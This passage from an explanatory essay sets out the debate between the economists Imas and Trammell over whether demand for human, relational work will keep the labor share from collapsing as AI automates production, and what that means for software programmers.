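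Trammell concludes that the preference for human work will probably slow the decline of the labor share but not reverse it. He accepts that he could be wrong, because there may never be a form of entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi play football or Magnus Carlsen play chess. Even then, a few stars could earn most of the money, and everyone else's share could fall toward zero.

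### Imas's reply and Trammell's answer

Imas responds that Trammell is asking a different question. Trammell asks what happens to the labor share in the very long run, while Imas asks where spending and jobs go in rich countries once commodities become cheap. The labor share could fall while the relational sector grows, as Hubmer's data suggest.

He also thinks performers are the wrong example, because singers earn a tiny share of national income while teachers, nurses and restaurant workers earn a large one. If people value the human part of those jobs, the relational sector is already substantial, and Trammell's Mongolians underestimated it by considering only songs.

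Most weavers and furniture makers lost their work to factories, which seems to count against Imas. He replies that most families were poor enough that a cheap shirt mattered more to them than who made it. Once everyone can afford plenty of shirts, he says, some may care about the tailor again. The rich already buy handmade goods, and he takes this as a sign of what others will do when they have more money.

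Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that if AI will also create new products, a forecast that leaves them out cannot show what will happen to workers. Imas's technical note leaves them out. Trammell objects most strongly to using today's rich as a guide to future spending. Rich people in the Dark Ages also spent more than the poor on human performers and handmade goods, but anyone who had used them to predict the spending of people hundreds of times richer would have been wrong. An American who now earns $40,000 may be as rich as someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, but spends money differently.

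A defender of Imas's view could say that medieval lords had no machine-made substitutes for their servants and musicians. Today's rich can buy almost anything that machines make and still spend part of their money on human services, so their spending is better evidence of what rich people want. But they can choose only among existing products, and Trammell's prediction is about products that AI has yet to invent.

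Imas accepts that this could decide the matter. He told Patel that if new machine-made products appear fast enough and human services don't develop at a similar pace, people could have all the relational goods they want and the labor share could still go to zero. The two economists therefore disagree more about how strong each part of the mechanism will be than about how it works.

### The evidence each side needs

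Historical data cannot settle the dispute, because companies have always needed workers. Spending on schools and hospitals grew as countries became richer, which seems to support Imas, but schools could not teach without teachers, so the growth doesn't show whether parents would pay extra for a human one. Trammell told Patel that nothing has ever been completely automated if you count the whole supply chain. Workers still earn about half of the income from making US computers and electronics, counting those who make the parts and machinery.

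The labor share may have been historically stable for reasons unrelated to a taste for human work. In a model described in Velic (2019), people keep demanding more sophisticated goods, and automating their production requires ever better machines. These machines stay scarce, so workers keep a substantial share of income. If that is why the labor share stayed high, it could fall quickly once AI made sophisticated machines plentiful.

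Imas needs evidence that richer people pay more for the human part of an otherwise identical service. He described to Patel a survey in which people would choose, at different prices, between a service provided entirely by machines and the same service with one task left to a person. The answers would show how much each human task is worth, and comparing people with different incomes would show whether that value rises with income. Nobody has collected such data across the economy. Because stated choices exaggerate what people pay, a real clinic or school that offered both versions would provide stronger evidence.

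The experiments on AI labels mostly don't settle whether spending would shift toward human work as incomes rise. They found little or no premium in real payments, but they tested stories, pictures and games, not nursing or teaching, and the sums were too small to show how a premium changes with income.

Trammell needs evidence that new products reduce spending on human services in general, not just on singers. Recordings, television and video games gave people many new ways to spend an evening, yet by Alan Krueger's count musicians kept the same share of the US workforce that they had in 1970. Trammell would expect that share to have fallen, while Imas would expect it to have risen as the country became much richer.

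His argument about time is easier to test. Researchers could check whether people who get access to very good AI companions, tutors or games spend less time with paid human providers. A large drop among people who could easily afford both would support him, because a lack of money would not explain it.

### What the models imply for software

Software falls on the automated side of both models. Imas defines relational goods as those where the buyer values the person involved, and the buyer of a payroll program does not meet whoever wrote it. He also describes monitoring AI systems and writing prompts as temporary roles in the automated part of the economy. Trammell's human-intrinsic goods require a person by definition, but a payroll program does not have to be written by a person.

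Higher incomes could greatly increase spending on software without increasing spending on programmers. In Trammell's terms, new software is one of the inventions that raise N, the limit on what machine goods can provide. A rich society might buy virtual worlds, personal tutors and medical programs that do not exist yet. If AI wrote them, they would draw money and time away from human services, and programmers would earn nothing from them.

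While AI still needs human help, cheaper software could create jobs for programmers. This would be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. Suppose 100 programmers write all of a country's software, and AI takes over nine-tenths of the work on each program. Those programmers could then produce ten times as much software.

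| Growth in the amount of software people want | Programmers needed if AI does 90% of the work | Programmers needed if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 5 times | 50 | 0 |
| 12 times | 120 | 0 |

Imas told Patel that demand for senior software engineers had, if anything, increased, while hiring of junior developers was a little below its earlier trend. Some people take such figures as evidence that demand for software grows fast enough to make up for automation. This may be true at present, but it depends on how much software people want and how much help AI needs, not on a preference for human-written code. As the last column shows, growing demand stops protecting programmers if AI can do the whole job.

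Income effects have favored high-skill workers in the past because the things richer people bought could not be made without them. Programmers may not gain in the same way, because AI can also write software. A hospital that gets more patients as incomes rise will need more scheduling software, but it will hire people to write it only if they are better or cheaper than AI.

Some software workers do jobs that Imas might count as relational, such as training nervous staff to use a new system or helping a client work out what he wants. If richer clients pay more for patient, personal attention, these jobs could grow along with those of teachers and therapists. But they would compete with those jobs for the same money, and the clients are usually companies, which don't value personal attention more as their profits rise.
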